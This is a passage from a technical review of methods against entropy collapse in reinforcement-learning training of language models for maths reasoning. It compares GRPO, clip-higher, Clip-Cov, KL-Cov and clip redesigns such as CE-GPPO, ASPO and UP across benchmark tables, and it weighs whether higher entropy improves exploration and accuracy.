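| AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 15.8 | 12.9 |
| AMC | 58.7 | 56.6 | 58.2 | 61.4 |
| MATH-500 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| OMNI-MATH | 27.9 | 29.8 | 30.5 | 29.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.7 | 43.3 | 44.1 | 42.6 |
| Minerva | 36.7 | 40.4 | 41.1 | 38.2 |
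| Published average | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Simple mean of the seven | 39.1 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 41.1 |

For Qwen2.5-32B:

| Benchmark | GRPO | Clip-higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.8 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.2 | 22.3 | 22.7 | 30.8 |
| AMC | 69.7 | 69.5 | 67.2 | 74.5 |
| MATH-500 | 84.2 | 77.2 | 87.0 | 84.6 |
| OMNI-MATH | 35.2 | 35.1 | 42.0 | 39.1 |
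| OlympiadBench | 43.6 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 49.0 |
| Minerva | 45.5 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
| Published average | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| Simple mean of the seven | 45.2 | 46.5 | 50.6 | 51.6 |

The published averages differ from the simple means of the benchmark scores by up to 1.3 points. This changes the ranking at 7B, where KL-Cov is 0.2 points ahead of Clip-Cov on the published average but 0.6 points behind on the simple mean. Both methods beat GRPO and clip-higher on either average.

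The ranking is less consistent on individual benchmarks. KL-Cov beat GRPO on all seven benchmarks at both model sizes, sometimes by less than a point. Clip-Cov scored slightly below GRPO on AMC at 7B and 2.5 points below it at 32B, so the claim that both methods improve every benchmark isn't quite right. At 7B, clip-higher beat KL-Cov on OMNI-MATH, OlympiadBench and Minerva. At 32B, clip-higher beat Clip-Cov on AIME 2024 and AMC but scored below ordinary GRPO on five benchmarks.

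The largest gains came with the 32B model, where KL-Cov's accuracy was 15.0 points higher than GRPO's on AIME 2024 and 14.6 points higher on AIME 2025. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more unused ability from pretraining, which exploration could bring out. Clip-higher alone gained 13.8 points on AIME 2024, so choosing tokens by covariance added little there, but on AIME 2025 KL-Cov was 8.5 points ahead of clip-higher.

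The comparison gives one score for each method and size, with no repeated training runs or error bars. Sampling noise alone could explain many of the 7B differences. On MATH-500, the 2-point gap between GRPO and KL-Cov is 10 problems out of 500. The 32B gains on AIME are much too large to be sampling noise alone, but without repeated runs it is unclear how much of them would recur with another random seed.

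The tuning was also uneven, since KL-Cov used a different fraction of tokens for each model size while clip-higher used the same limit of 0.28 for both. Cui and colleagues report that clip-higher raised accuracy early in training, then became unstable and declined. This may mean that 0.28 was too high for a run with eight updates per round. KL-Cov kept entropy at more than ten times the baseline's plateau, with a steadier curve.

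### Tests by other groups

Both methods need only a few changed lines of code, and verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the open training library verl, provides scripts for running KL-Cov at both model sizes. Later papers use widely varying settings, so results reported for KL-Cov don't all describe the same algorithm. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses both methods as baselines, with Clip-Cov's original band and fraction. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), on training with very few examples, applies KL-Cov to the top 0.02% of tokens. *Two is better than one* applies it to the top 2% and keeps the ordinary clip for the rest.

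Jin and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four updates per round. They also ran a control that removed the gradients of a small random subset of tokens with positive advantages, regardless of covariance. They averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Final entropy | Mean@64 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
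| Random removal | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |

Neither method raised mean@64 here, whereas the gains at 7B in the original comparison were about two points. Pass@64 rose by 4.6 points with Clip-Cov and 3.2 with KL-Cov, and Clip-Cov had the highest pass@64 of all the variants trained. Accuracy on coding problems was below 8% with both methods, compared with 12.4% for GRPO.

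Jin and colleagues stress that removing tokens at random roughly matched Clip-Cov's average accuracy (mean@64), which they take as evidence that positive advantages drive entropy collapse. But Clip-Cov ended with 3.6 times the entropy and solved 2.7 percentage points more of the problems within 64 tries, so which tokens are removed may affect diversity. The number of tokens removed could also explain the difference, since the comparison doesn't isolate either factor.

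In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the highest-scoring method depended on model size. Each run made one pass over 8,000 problems, and the accuracies are averages over five benchmarks. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov scored highest at 27.8%, compared with 24.4% for GRPO and 23.4% for KL-Cov. At 7 billion, KL-Cov scored highest at 35.7%, compared with 31.7% for GRPO. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and each model answered each problem once, so one more correct answer on either benchmark raises its score by 3.3 percentage points.

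The 3-billion-parameter Clip-Cov model also finished with some of the lowest entropy in the comparison, even though the method is meant to prevent entropy collapse. Small batches may be the reason. A single pass over the training data took more than 4,000 steps, so if each step was one update, each update covered at most two problems, or 16 responses. With the original fraction, Clip-Cov would remove only a handful of tokens from a batch that small.

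In the 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run, accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Responses ran on to the length limit, and the share that gave an answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. During this period, most updates had no differences in reward to learn from. Without those differences, all advantages are zero and so are all scores, so Clip-Cov selected no tokens. Clip-Cov can't help a model out of that state, and it's impossible to know from one run whether Clip-Cov helped cause it.

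Verma used Clip-Cov on a harder kind of task, training Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching over several turns. In the first version of the agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. An entropy bonus made entropy either collapse or explode, depending on the coefficient, and clip-higher only delayed the collapse. The fifth version added Clip-Cov with the original settings. Entropy then swung up and down by smaller and smaller amounts, and Verma first recorded an equilibrium at 0.73. He stopped calling it an equilibrium because entropy was still drifting down towards 0.64 by step 750.

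This result can't be attributed to Clip-Cov alone, because the fifth version also kept the upper limit at 0.28 and used a reward that counted search behaviour only when the answer was correct. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy also stayed up, but accuracy fluctuated. The book's explanation also differs from the algorithm. A comment in its sample code describes computing the score from raw probabilities instead of log-probabilities, and removing the top fraction of tokens instead of a random selection from a band. Using raw probabilities would shrink the differences among rare tokens that produce the extreme scores.

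The accuracy figures are also uncertain. Verma first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions, with a margin of error of ±16 points. When he re-tested those checkpoints on 500 questions, their peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points. The Clip-Cov agent scored 30.8% overall in one 500-question evaluation and about 23.1% in a later one, and Verma hasn't established which figure is correct. It ranked first among the five versions in both evaluations.

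Clip-Cov worked less well in two other uses. In a version that changed the number of search turns during training, it gave an early gain, but response length later collapsed. On a coding task with a 14-billion-parameter model, entropy moved erratically and Clip-Cov sometimes overcorrected. The evidence for the coding result is weak, because the book describes the run's behaviour in one table but lists it as not yet done in another.

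## What do other redesigns of the clip show?

Clip-higher raises only the upper limit of the clip. Later methods change what happens to a token's gradient once its probability ratio passes a limit, how much the token counts before then, or how the limits change during training. If changing one part of the clip slows the fall in entropy, that part probably contributed to the fall.

Three of these methods change token weights. In the ordinary objective, training multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability by the advantage and by a weight, which equals the importance ratio unless the clip sets it to zero. *CE-GPPO* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a limited weight for clipped tokens. *ASPO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) inverts the ratio for tokens with positive advantages. *UP* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the upper clip and gives all tokens with positive advantages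 a weight of 1. The table shows the weight of a token with a positive advantage at three ratios, with a clip limit of 0.2.

| Rule | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary clip | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| upper clip removed | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| CE-GPPO, full weight above the limit | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| ASPO | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0 |
| UP | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Keeping the gradients of clipped tokens

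CE-GPPO replaces the constant that the ordinary objective uses for a clipped token with a term that still has a gradient:

$$\beta_1\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\text{sg}(r)}\,r\hat{A} \;\;\text{(lower clip)}, \qquad \beta_2\,\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\text{sg}(r)}\,r\hat{A} \;\;\text{(upper clip)}$$

The stop-gradient operation, sg, makes the trainer treat a number as a constant. The fraction $r/\text{sg}(r)$ therefore always equals 1, but its gradient is that of the token's log-probability. This gradient is weighted by $\beta_1(1-\varepsilon)$ below the lower limit and $\beta_2(1+\varepsilon)$ above the upper one, however far the ratio has moved. With ε = 0.2, β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 1, the weights are 0.4 and 1.2. Setting both coefficients to zero restores the ordinary clip. CE-GPPO takes the idea of preserving clipped gradients from *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a reasoning model by many of the same authors,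 and adds separate coefficients for the two sides.

Su and colleagues choose the coefficients by sorting tokens into four classes, according to how an update affects entropy:

| Advantage | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| positive | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| negative | entropy rises | entropy falls |

When Su and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, most tokens outside the clip range had low probability. The upper clip therefore mainly removes updates that would raise entropy, and they expect this to cause entropy collapse. The lower clip mainly removes updates that would reduce entropy by suppressing rare tokens in wrong responses, and they expect this to make entropy grow out of control. *DAPO* had already made the argument about the upper clip, and the claim about the lower clip fits the entropy explosion in Park and colleagues' runs.

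Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the four classes on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*. In each run, they preserved gradients at ratios between 0.7 and 1.3 for a single class. They counted probabilities above 0.7 as likely and those below 0.3 as unlikely. Entropy moved in the predicted direction for all four classes.

The coefficients also moved entropy as predicted. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1, which restores only the gradients that the upper clip removes, the entropy of the 7-billion-parameter model rose steadily early in training, whereas under ordinary GRPO it collapsed. Accuracy didn't clearly benefit from the rise. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.5, the entropy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell quickly, and its accuracy declined once entropy was low enough. (One passage in *CE-GPPO* swaps the roles of β₁ and β₂, but the formula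 and the experiments agree with the description here.)

Su and colleagues preferred intermediate settings, with β₁ at 0.5 or 0.75 and β₂ at 1. Under these settings, entropy declined slowly. Under clip-higher, entropy rose early and rebounded after about 300 steps, which they regard as excessive exploration.

Preserving every token's gradient isn't enough by itself to prevent entropy collapse. CISPO, a method introduced with the MiniMax-M1 language model, also does this, and it limits each token's weight to the clip range. When it was used to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model, entropy dropped sharply late in training and accuracy fell too. CISPO gives a clipped token in a wrong response a weight of 0.8, twice what CE-GPPO gives it with β₁ = 0.5, so it suppresses rare tokens more strongly. It also raises the weight of a rewarded token from 0.6 to 0.8 when the token's ratio is 0.6, and lowers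 the weight of a penalised token from 1.5 to 1.2 when its ratio is 1.5, whereas CE-GPPO keeps both weights equal to the ratios. Su and colleagues attribute CISPO's failure to both differences but didn't test them separately. The failure may also depend on the model, because CISPO beat GRPO by 3.6 points when Fan and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B, although entropy still declined.

### Inverting the ratio

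ASPO keeps the upper clip and changes the weights of the tokens that remain. All tokens in a GRPO response share one advantage, so their relative weights depend only on their ratios. If two tokens in a correct response have ratios of 0.8 and 1.2, where 1.2 is the upper limit, their ordinary weights are also 0.8 and 1.2. The token whose probability has risen therefore gets 1.5 times the weight of the one whose probability has fallen. Wang and colleagues argue that this is backwards, because the token that has fallen needs the larger update. They also argue that the imbalance reinforces itself, since a larger update raises the ratio further.

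For positive advantages, ASPO replaces the ratio with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}\,\pi_\theta}{\text{sg}(\pi_\theta^2)}$$

which equals $1/r$. The two tokens now get weights of 1.25 and 0.83. Tokens with negative advantages keep the ordinary ratio, which already gives less weight to those that have moved furthest in the intended direction.

Inversion creates a new risk of very large weights when a token's probability has fallen sharply. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the ordinary weight is 1/9 and the inverted weight is 9. ASPO therefore caps large weights while keeping the gradient. Without the cap, the size of the gradient spiked during training.

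*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper, reports that the entropy of Qwen3-4B fell more gradually with ASPO than with GRPO and then levelled off. Two simpler changes also slowed the fall: setting every weight to 1, and giving all tokens in a correct response that response's average ratio. All three methods kept the upper clip, so entropy can fall more slowly even when the limit stays at 0.2.

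The explanation is less convincing than the result because it tends to equate a high ratio with a high probability. Rare tokens tend to have the highest ratios, since their ratios move furthest. Inversion therefore takes the most weight from rare tokens whose probability has risen, which should lower entropy according to the covariance formula. It also adds weight to rare tokens whose probability has fallen, which should raise entropy. Wang and colleagues don't measure which effect is larger.

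Slower learning could also account for part of the result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that inversion reduces the average weight in correct responses and slows the early rise in reward. Jin and colleagues found that training only on positive advantages drove entropy close to zero, so giving correct responses less weight should slow the decline in entropy regardless of how that weight is distributed among tokens. The run with response averages is evidence that slower learning is not the only cause, because entropy still fell more slowly when the differences between tokens were removed and the average weight of each correct response stayed about the same.

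### Removing the upper clip

UP treats the two signs of the advantage differently. For wrong responses it keeps the ordinary clip. For correct ones it uses

$$\hat{A}\,\frac{\pi_\theta}{\text{sg}(\pi_\theta)}$$

which has the same gradient as $\hat{A}\ln\pi_\theta$. Fan and colleagues describe this as mathematically equivalent to the plain policy gradient. The formula for each token is the same, but the plain policy gradient uses responses from the current model, and UP uses responses from the old policy without correcting for the difference.

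UP drops the ratio as well as the limit, because an unclipped ratio can multiply the gradient. Fan and colleagues tested whether dropping the ratio is necessary by training Qwen3-14B-Base with DAPO's objective and an infinite upper limit, which removes the limit but keeps the ratio. Training looked stable for about 80 steps, then the gradient norm (the gradient's overall size) grew to 10¹³. With UP, the gradient norm and the drift from the reference model stayed close to or slightly below those of standard DAPO. An unclipped run can therefore look stable for a while before it fails, which matters when judging earlier results such as the stable unclipped run by Jin and colleagues with four updates per round.

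When the ratio and the clip were removed for both signs, training broke down within 25 steps. The logit gradient may explain why wrong responses are the harder case. If every token has a weight of 1, the gradient on a rewarded token's logit shrinks as the token's probability approaches 1, but the gradient on a penalised token's logit reaches full strength as the token's probability approaches zero. The ratio would normally weaken the gradient on the penalised token. For example, if the token's probability has fallen from 0.1 to 0.001, the ratio reduces the gradient to a hundredth.

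Wang and colleagues also trained with every weight set to 1, but they kept both clips, and their run was smoother than ordinary GRPO. Together, the two experiments suggest that the lower clip can keep training stable even when every weight is 1. This conclusion is tentative because the models and settings differed.

*ASymPO* (2026) provides further evidence that replacing the ratio with a weight of 1 doesn't guarantee stability. It studies asynchronous training, in which the model keeps generating responses while the trainer updates it, so the responses can come from an outdated version. Two objectives without ratios broke down in all three model families tested. Two others without ratios remained stable, but they rebalanced the updates from correct and wrong responses. The failed objectives lacked UP's lower clip, so they resemble Fan and colleagues' failed control more than UP.

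UP's entropy was higher than DAPO's on Qwen3-14B-Base. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-8B, UP's entropy rose throughout training, while entropy declined steadily with nine of the eleven other methods. The exceptions were ASPO and W-REINFORCE, which, like UP, treat correct and wrong responses differently. The comparison is outside evidence that ASPO preserves entropy.

### Moving the limits during training

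The methods so far apply the same rule from start to finish. Chen and colleagues instead change the limits over a run of 400 steps, so that entropy follows a chosen course. They make both limits depend on the token's current probability $p$, which the trainer treats as a constant:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.5 - 0.25p, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.3 - 0.13p$$

| Current probability | Upper limit | Lower limit |
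|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Using the upper formula raises entropy, and using the lower formula reduces it. Chen and colleagues combine them in three schedules:

- **Increase, then decrease.** The upper limit starts at its formula and shrinks to 0.2 by the midpoint. The lower limit then moves from 0.2 to its formula.
- **Decrease, increase, decrease.** Both limits start at 0.2. The upper limit moves to its formula by the midpoint and stays there, and the lower limit then moves to its own.
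- **Oscillate.** The trainer switches to the upper formula when entropy falls to 20% of its initial value, and to the lower formula when entropy exceeds a ceiling. The ceiling falls steadily from the initial entropy to the 20% floor.

Only the oscillating schedule responds to measured entropy. If entropy started at 0.37, its floor would be 0.07 and its ceiling halfway through training would be 0.22. These bounds address Jin and colleagues' complaint that clip-higher pushes entropy up without a target. The other two schedules depend only on how far training has progressed, so they can't correct a run in which entropy changes faster or slower than expected.

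Chen and colleagues also replaced the formulas in the schedules with ordinary clip-higher and its counterpart for the lower limit. The planned rises and falls didn't appear, and entropy still collapsed. They conclude that the limits need to vary with token probability. But their upper formula is looser than 0.28 for every token with a probability below 0.88, so if the replacement used the usual 0.28, it was also a much weaker intervention. Testing a fixed upper limit of about 0.45 would show whether the variation matters or just the size of the limit.

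CE-GPPO gives some independent support for changing settings partway through training. When Su and colleagues raised β₁ from 0 to 0.5 at step 585, entropy, which had been drifting up, declined, and accuracy improved further.

### Scores against clip-higher

CE-GPPO, UP and the moving limits each have a direct comparison with clip-higher. The scores are percentages, averaged where there are several mathematics benchmarks.

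| Method and model | Benchmarks | Clip-higher | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE-GPPO, 1.5B, β₁ = 0.5 | 5 | 52.4 | 54.9 |
| CE-GPPO, 1.5B, β₁ = 0.75 | 5 | 52.4 | 54.1 |
| CE-GPPO, 7B, β₁ = 0.5 | 5 | 64.5 | 65.3 |
| CE-GPPO, 7B, β₁ = 0.75 | 5 | 64.5 | 67.5 |
| moving limits, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 6 | 53.6 | 53.9 to 56.1 |
| moving limits, Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 47.8 | 47.4 to 48.4 |
| UP, Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | 47.7 | 51.2 |

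Su and colleagues claim that CE-GPPO's advantage over clip-higher grows with model size, from 2.5 to 3 points. That comparison uses the better β₁ for each model. With β₁ fixed at 0.5, the advantage shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.8 as model size increases. Clip-higher was tested at only one setting, 0.28, so its results couldn't benefit from tuning in the same way.

Choosing among the three schedules raises the same problem. The schedule that increases and then decreases entropy scored best on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 2.5 points above clip-higher, but slightly below clip-higher on Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues recommend it for models that have had supervised fine-tuning, and the three-phase schedule for base models. Both models tested here are base models, so the results don't support that rule. They describe their error bars as small but don't show them.

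UP's gain of 3.4 points is the difference between the highest scores each run reached on 30 problems, which amounts to about one problem. Comparing peaks favours runs whose scores fluctuate more. On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, UP gained 3.0 points when combined with GSPO, which clips whole responses instead of tokens.

ASPO and its GRPO baseline both used clipping limits of 0.2, so the paper does not compare ASPO with clip-higher. ASPO raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 2.4 to 5.8 points across four models. For Qwen3-4B, the score rose 3.4 points, from 61.6 to 65.0. Setting all weights to 1 raised it to 63.5, and using response averages raised it to 64.0, so more than half the gain was possible without inversion. The effect of setting the weights to 1 is itself uncertain. In the first version of the paper, with 12 updates per round, that change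 left peak accuracy about 0.4 points below the baseline, a difference that Wang and colleagues attributed to random fluctuation.

Fan and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen3-8B. Averaged over five benchmarks, UP scored 61.3, ASPO 59.7, CISPO 59.4 and GRPO 55.8. The comparison did not include clip-higher. GSPO scored 60.2 although its entropy fell, and W-REINFORCE scored 57.0 although it kept its entropy, so it is hard to attribute UP's lead to entropy alone.

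### Clip, ratio or reward?

CE-GPPO gives the strongest support to the clip explanation because it changes only the gradients that the clip would have removed. When it restored those gradients on the upper side, entropy rose instead of collapsing, and the effect of restoring them on the lower side also fits the explanation. ASPO supports a different cause, the way training distributes and scales updates from correct responses, because it helps even with the upper clip in place.

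The moving limits show that the clip can steer entropy, but they don't establish what makes entropy fall. The schedules with ordinary clip-higher failed, which fits the view that the reward keeps pulling entropy down and a small change in the limit may be too weak to offset it. UP's result is the hardest to interpret because UP removes both the ratio and the clip. Fan and colleagues report the gradient norm and drift of the run that removed only the clip, but not its entropy, so the effects of the two changes on entropy can't be separated.

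The evidence on entropy is stronger than the evidence on accuracy. Several groups saw entropy move in the predicted direction, but the accuracy gains over clip-higher are no larger than the differences between studies in how clip-higher compares with GRPO. Clip-higher beat GRPO by 3.3 and 4.0 points in Su and colleagues' runs and by 2.2 and 1.1 in Chen and colleagues', but scored a point below GRPO in Jin and colleagues'. The group that proposed each method ran the direct comparisons, on models with at most 14 billion parameters. KL-Cov's advantage over clip-higher differed several-fold between 7 and 32 billion parameters, so the ranking of these methods could change in larger models.

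## Does higher entropy mean better exploration?

Clip-higher, Clip-Cov and several of the redesigns can keep entropy up. This helps only if the model's samples differ in ways that matter for solving problems and training on them produces a better model. Higher entropy guarantees neither, because it can also come from varied wording or more mistakes.

### A formula that predicts accuracy from entropy

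The belief that low entropy holds back accuracy owes much to Cui and colleagues. They measured validation accuracy $R$ and token entropy $H$ every four rounds, in runs with no entropy bonus or KL penalty, and found that the two fit

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and training set. Two constants were enough to fit more than 200 measurements. Since $e^H$ is the effective number of choices per token, the formula amounts to a straight line, in which each reduction in the number of choices brings a proportional gain in accuracy.

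Entropy can't fall below zero, where $e^H = 1$, so the formula's maximum accuracy is $b-a$. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 40% while entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Then $a$ is about 37, $b$ is about 81, and the maximum is 44%. Cui and colleagues interpret this maximum as a ceiling. On their interpretation, the model has little entropy left, so further training can add at most four points unless something raises entropy again.

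The formula could help forecast an ordinary run's final accuracy from early measurements, but it can't predict the effect of an intervention. Taken literally, it implies that raising entropy from 0.1 back to 0.5 would return accuracy to 20%, which would make clip-higher and KL-Cov harmful. Restricting the formula to runs without intervention avoids this conclusion, but then it also provides no evidence that an intervention would raise the accuracy ceiling.

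The close fit is also weaker evidence than 200 independent measurements would be, because the measurements in a run come from the same model at successive points in training. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly and then level off, so plotting one against the other usually gives a smooth line, whether or not one causes the other.

### Holding entropy steady

Jin and colleagues ran a more direct test by holding entropy near its starting value. They used an adaptive entropy bonus that acts only while entropy is below a target, which they set to 0.366, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. The trainer raises the bonus's coefficient by a fixed amount at each step below the target and lowers it at each step above.

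Entropy dropped sharply at first, then climbed back and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook ordinary GRPO, which levelled off early. Average mean@64 over the five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% before training to 45.4%, with a final entropy of 0.309. On a curve of the form $-a\,e^H+b$ drawn through the start and end of the ordinary run, accuracy at that entropy would be only about 25%. The comparison is rough because the accuracy comes from the best checkpoint and the entropy from the last one, but this mismatch is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points. A model can evidently gain accuracy without losing much entropy.

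However, the preserved entropy brought only a small benefit. Ordinary GRPO reached a mean@64 of 45.0% with a final entropy of 0.018. The difference in pass@64 was larger, at 73.8% against 71.3%.

Four methods in the same set of experiments ended with nearly equal entropy. One of them, positive-advantage reweighting, raises the weight of tokens with positive advantages by 0.05 when entropy is above 0.2 and lowers it by 0.05 when entropy is below 0.2.

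| Method | Final entropy | Mean@64 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-advantage reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1 | 72.1 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |

All four beat ordinary GRPO's pass@64, which fits the idea that entropy preserves coverage. But the differences among them are as large as the typical difference between a method that preserves entropy and one that doesn't. GRPO with one update per round also reached a pass@64 of 74.4% with an entropy of only 0.118. The way a method raises entropy therefore seems to matter about as much as the size of the increase, although each row comes from a single run.

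### Different words or different solutions?

Jin and colleagues also tested whether higher entropy makes responses more varied. They trained the model with entropy coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, where the negative value rewards certainty, and sampled responses to AIME 2024 problems throughout training. To compute their main measure, n-gram diversity, they took the share of distinct sequences among all sequences of each length from one to five tokens, then multiplied the five shares. For two identical responses with no internal repetition, each share is one half, so the diversity is 1/32.

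N-gram diversity followed entropy closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 over the four runs. This is expected, because a model that chooses among more tokens will write more distinct sequences. Higher n-gram diversity doesn't show that the model found new methods, since replacing "therefore" with "so" throughout a proof also raises it, as does adding nonsense.

Yu and colleagues measured variety in the solutions themselves by grouping correct responses by mathematical strategy. They used an automatic classification that people audited, and excluded responses with invalid reasoning. They calculated the effective number of strategies the same way as the effective number of choices per token. If a model solves a problem by algebra half the time and by geometry half the time, the effective number is 2. If training shifts the split to 90% and 10%, the number falls to 1.38, even though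 the model still uses both methods.

Every trained model for which Yu and colleagues report this measure had lost some of its range of strategies. Models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems when given many attempts, but Yu and colleagues call this association exploratory. This kind of evidence is the most relevant to the exploration argument, but there is still little of it.

### Entropy in wrong answers

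Average token entropy also mixes correct and wrong responses. If $p$ is the share of correct responses to a problem, then

$$H = p\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the average token entropies of correct and wrong responses. Wrong responses had the higher entropy in all 12 of the trained models that Yu and colleagues compared. As a model gets more answers right, its average entropy can therefore fall even if neither group becomes less varied.

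Average entropy can fall simply because the model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose correct responses have an entropy of 0.1 and wrong ones 0.3. If training raises the share of correct responses from 50% to 80% and changes nothing else, average entropy falls from 0.2 to 0.14, a 30% drop. A method can also keep average entropy high by preserving uncertainty that mostly leads to wrong answers.

This may partly explain why entropy was a poor guide to accuracy in the six-method comparison. GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its models solved 61% of MATH500 at 3 billion parameters and 71% at 7 billion. At 7 billion, DAPO had the best MATH500 accuracy when the model always chose its most likely token, at 77.2%, but KL-Cov had a higher pass@64, at 94.0% against DAPO's 92.6%. The methods' ranking changed with model size and measure, and it didn't match their ranking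 by entropy.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Narrowing can also make a model's confidence less informative. Jin and colleagues found that, after GRPO, the average log-probability per token was higher for both correct and wrong responses, and the gap in favour of correct ones was smaller. The effect was largest with the negative entropy coefficient, smaller without an entropy bonus, and smaller still with coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002.

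They call this miscalibration. Calibration usually means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Their test measures only whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Losing that separation still matters in practice, because a system that generates several answers and keeps the most confident one gains less from doing so when wrong answers look almost as confident as right ones. An entropy bonus reduced this problem, a benefit that doesn't appear in accuracy scores.

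### Coverage with many attempts

If entropy aids exploration, the benefit should be clearest in pass@k. Park and colleagues ran the best-replicated test, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the *DAPO* problems three times with each of three clip settings. They averaged the scores from steps 190, 200 and 210 of each run. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over the three runs, in percent, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and AMC 2023.

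| Clip | Pass@32 | Mean@32 |
|---|---|---|
| both limits at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| no upper clip | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |
| no lower clip | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |

Removing the upper clip, which raises entropy, added 5 points to pass@32 and almost nothing to mean@32. There were only three runs per setting, and if we treat them as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the pass@32 gain is roughly −1 to 11 points.

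The gain was largest on AIME 2024, where pass@32 rose from 26.3% to 38.2%, a difference of three to four problems out of 30. Mean@32 on the same problems was 14.3% with the clip and 14.6% without it. The model therefore produced about as many correct responses with the clip as without it, but spread them over more problems. Useful exploration should have this effect, because a problem with no correct responses provides no training signal in GRPO.

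On MATH500, by contrast, average pass@32 fell from 88.3% to 85.7% without the upper clip. It varied between runs about as widely as mean accuracy did.

Park and colleagues found a similar pattern across the 15 combinations of clip limits they tried on GSM8K. Pass@32 rose with entropy by all four correlation measures they used, while mean@32 showed no clear upward or downward trend. This is stronger evidence than the fit by Cui and colleagues because Park and colleagues changed the entropy by adjusting the clip limits, rather than only observing its decline. It still doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, because the clip limits also affect how fast the model learns and which tokens it learns from.

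Jin and colleagues calculated the same kind of correlation for each of their benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Entropy and mean@64 | Entropy and pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva Math | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval | 0.63 | −0.32 |

In mathematics, the models' training domain, higher entropy was associated with higher pass@64 on every benchmark but had little consistent relationship with mean@64. This pattern did not hold for coding or instruction following.

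The strong negative correlation on LiveCodeBench may partly reflect how the models generated their answers. Jin and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A single badly chosen token can break a program, so the extra randomness of a high-entropy model can sharply lower its accuracy. The clip-higher model's mean@64 on LiveCodeBench was less than half of ordinary GRPO's, but its pass@64 was only two points lower, at 32.4% against 34.6%. It could still solve nearly as many problems within 64 attempts, but far less reliably. A lower temperature, which favours likely tokens, might recover much of the difference.

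### Do trained models solve problems that their base models can't?

A trained model can have a higher pass@k than another trained model and still score below the untrained model. The next table therefore compares pass@64 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training and after four of the runs by Jin and colleagues. The Clip-higher and Clip-Cov runs both used four updates per round.

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO, 1 update | GRPO, 4 updates | Clip-higher | Clip-Cov |
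|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| MATH500 | 95.6 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 95.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 92.5 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Minerva Math | 60.3 | 64.3 | 55.5 | 64.0 | 62.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.2 | 33.5 | 34.6 | 32.4 | 34.6 |
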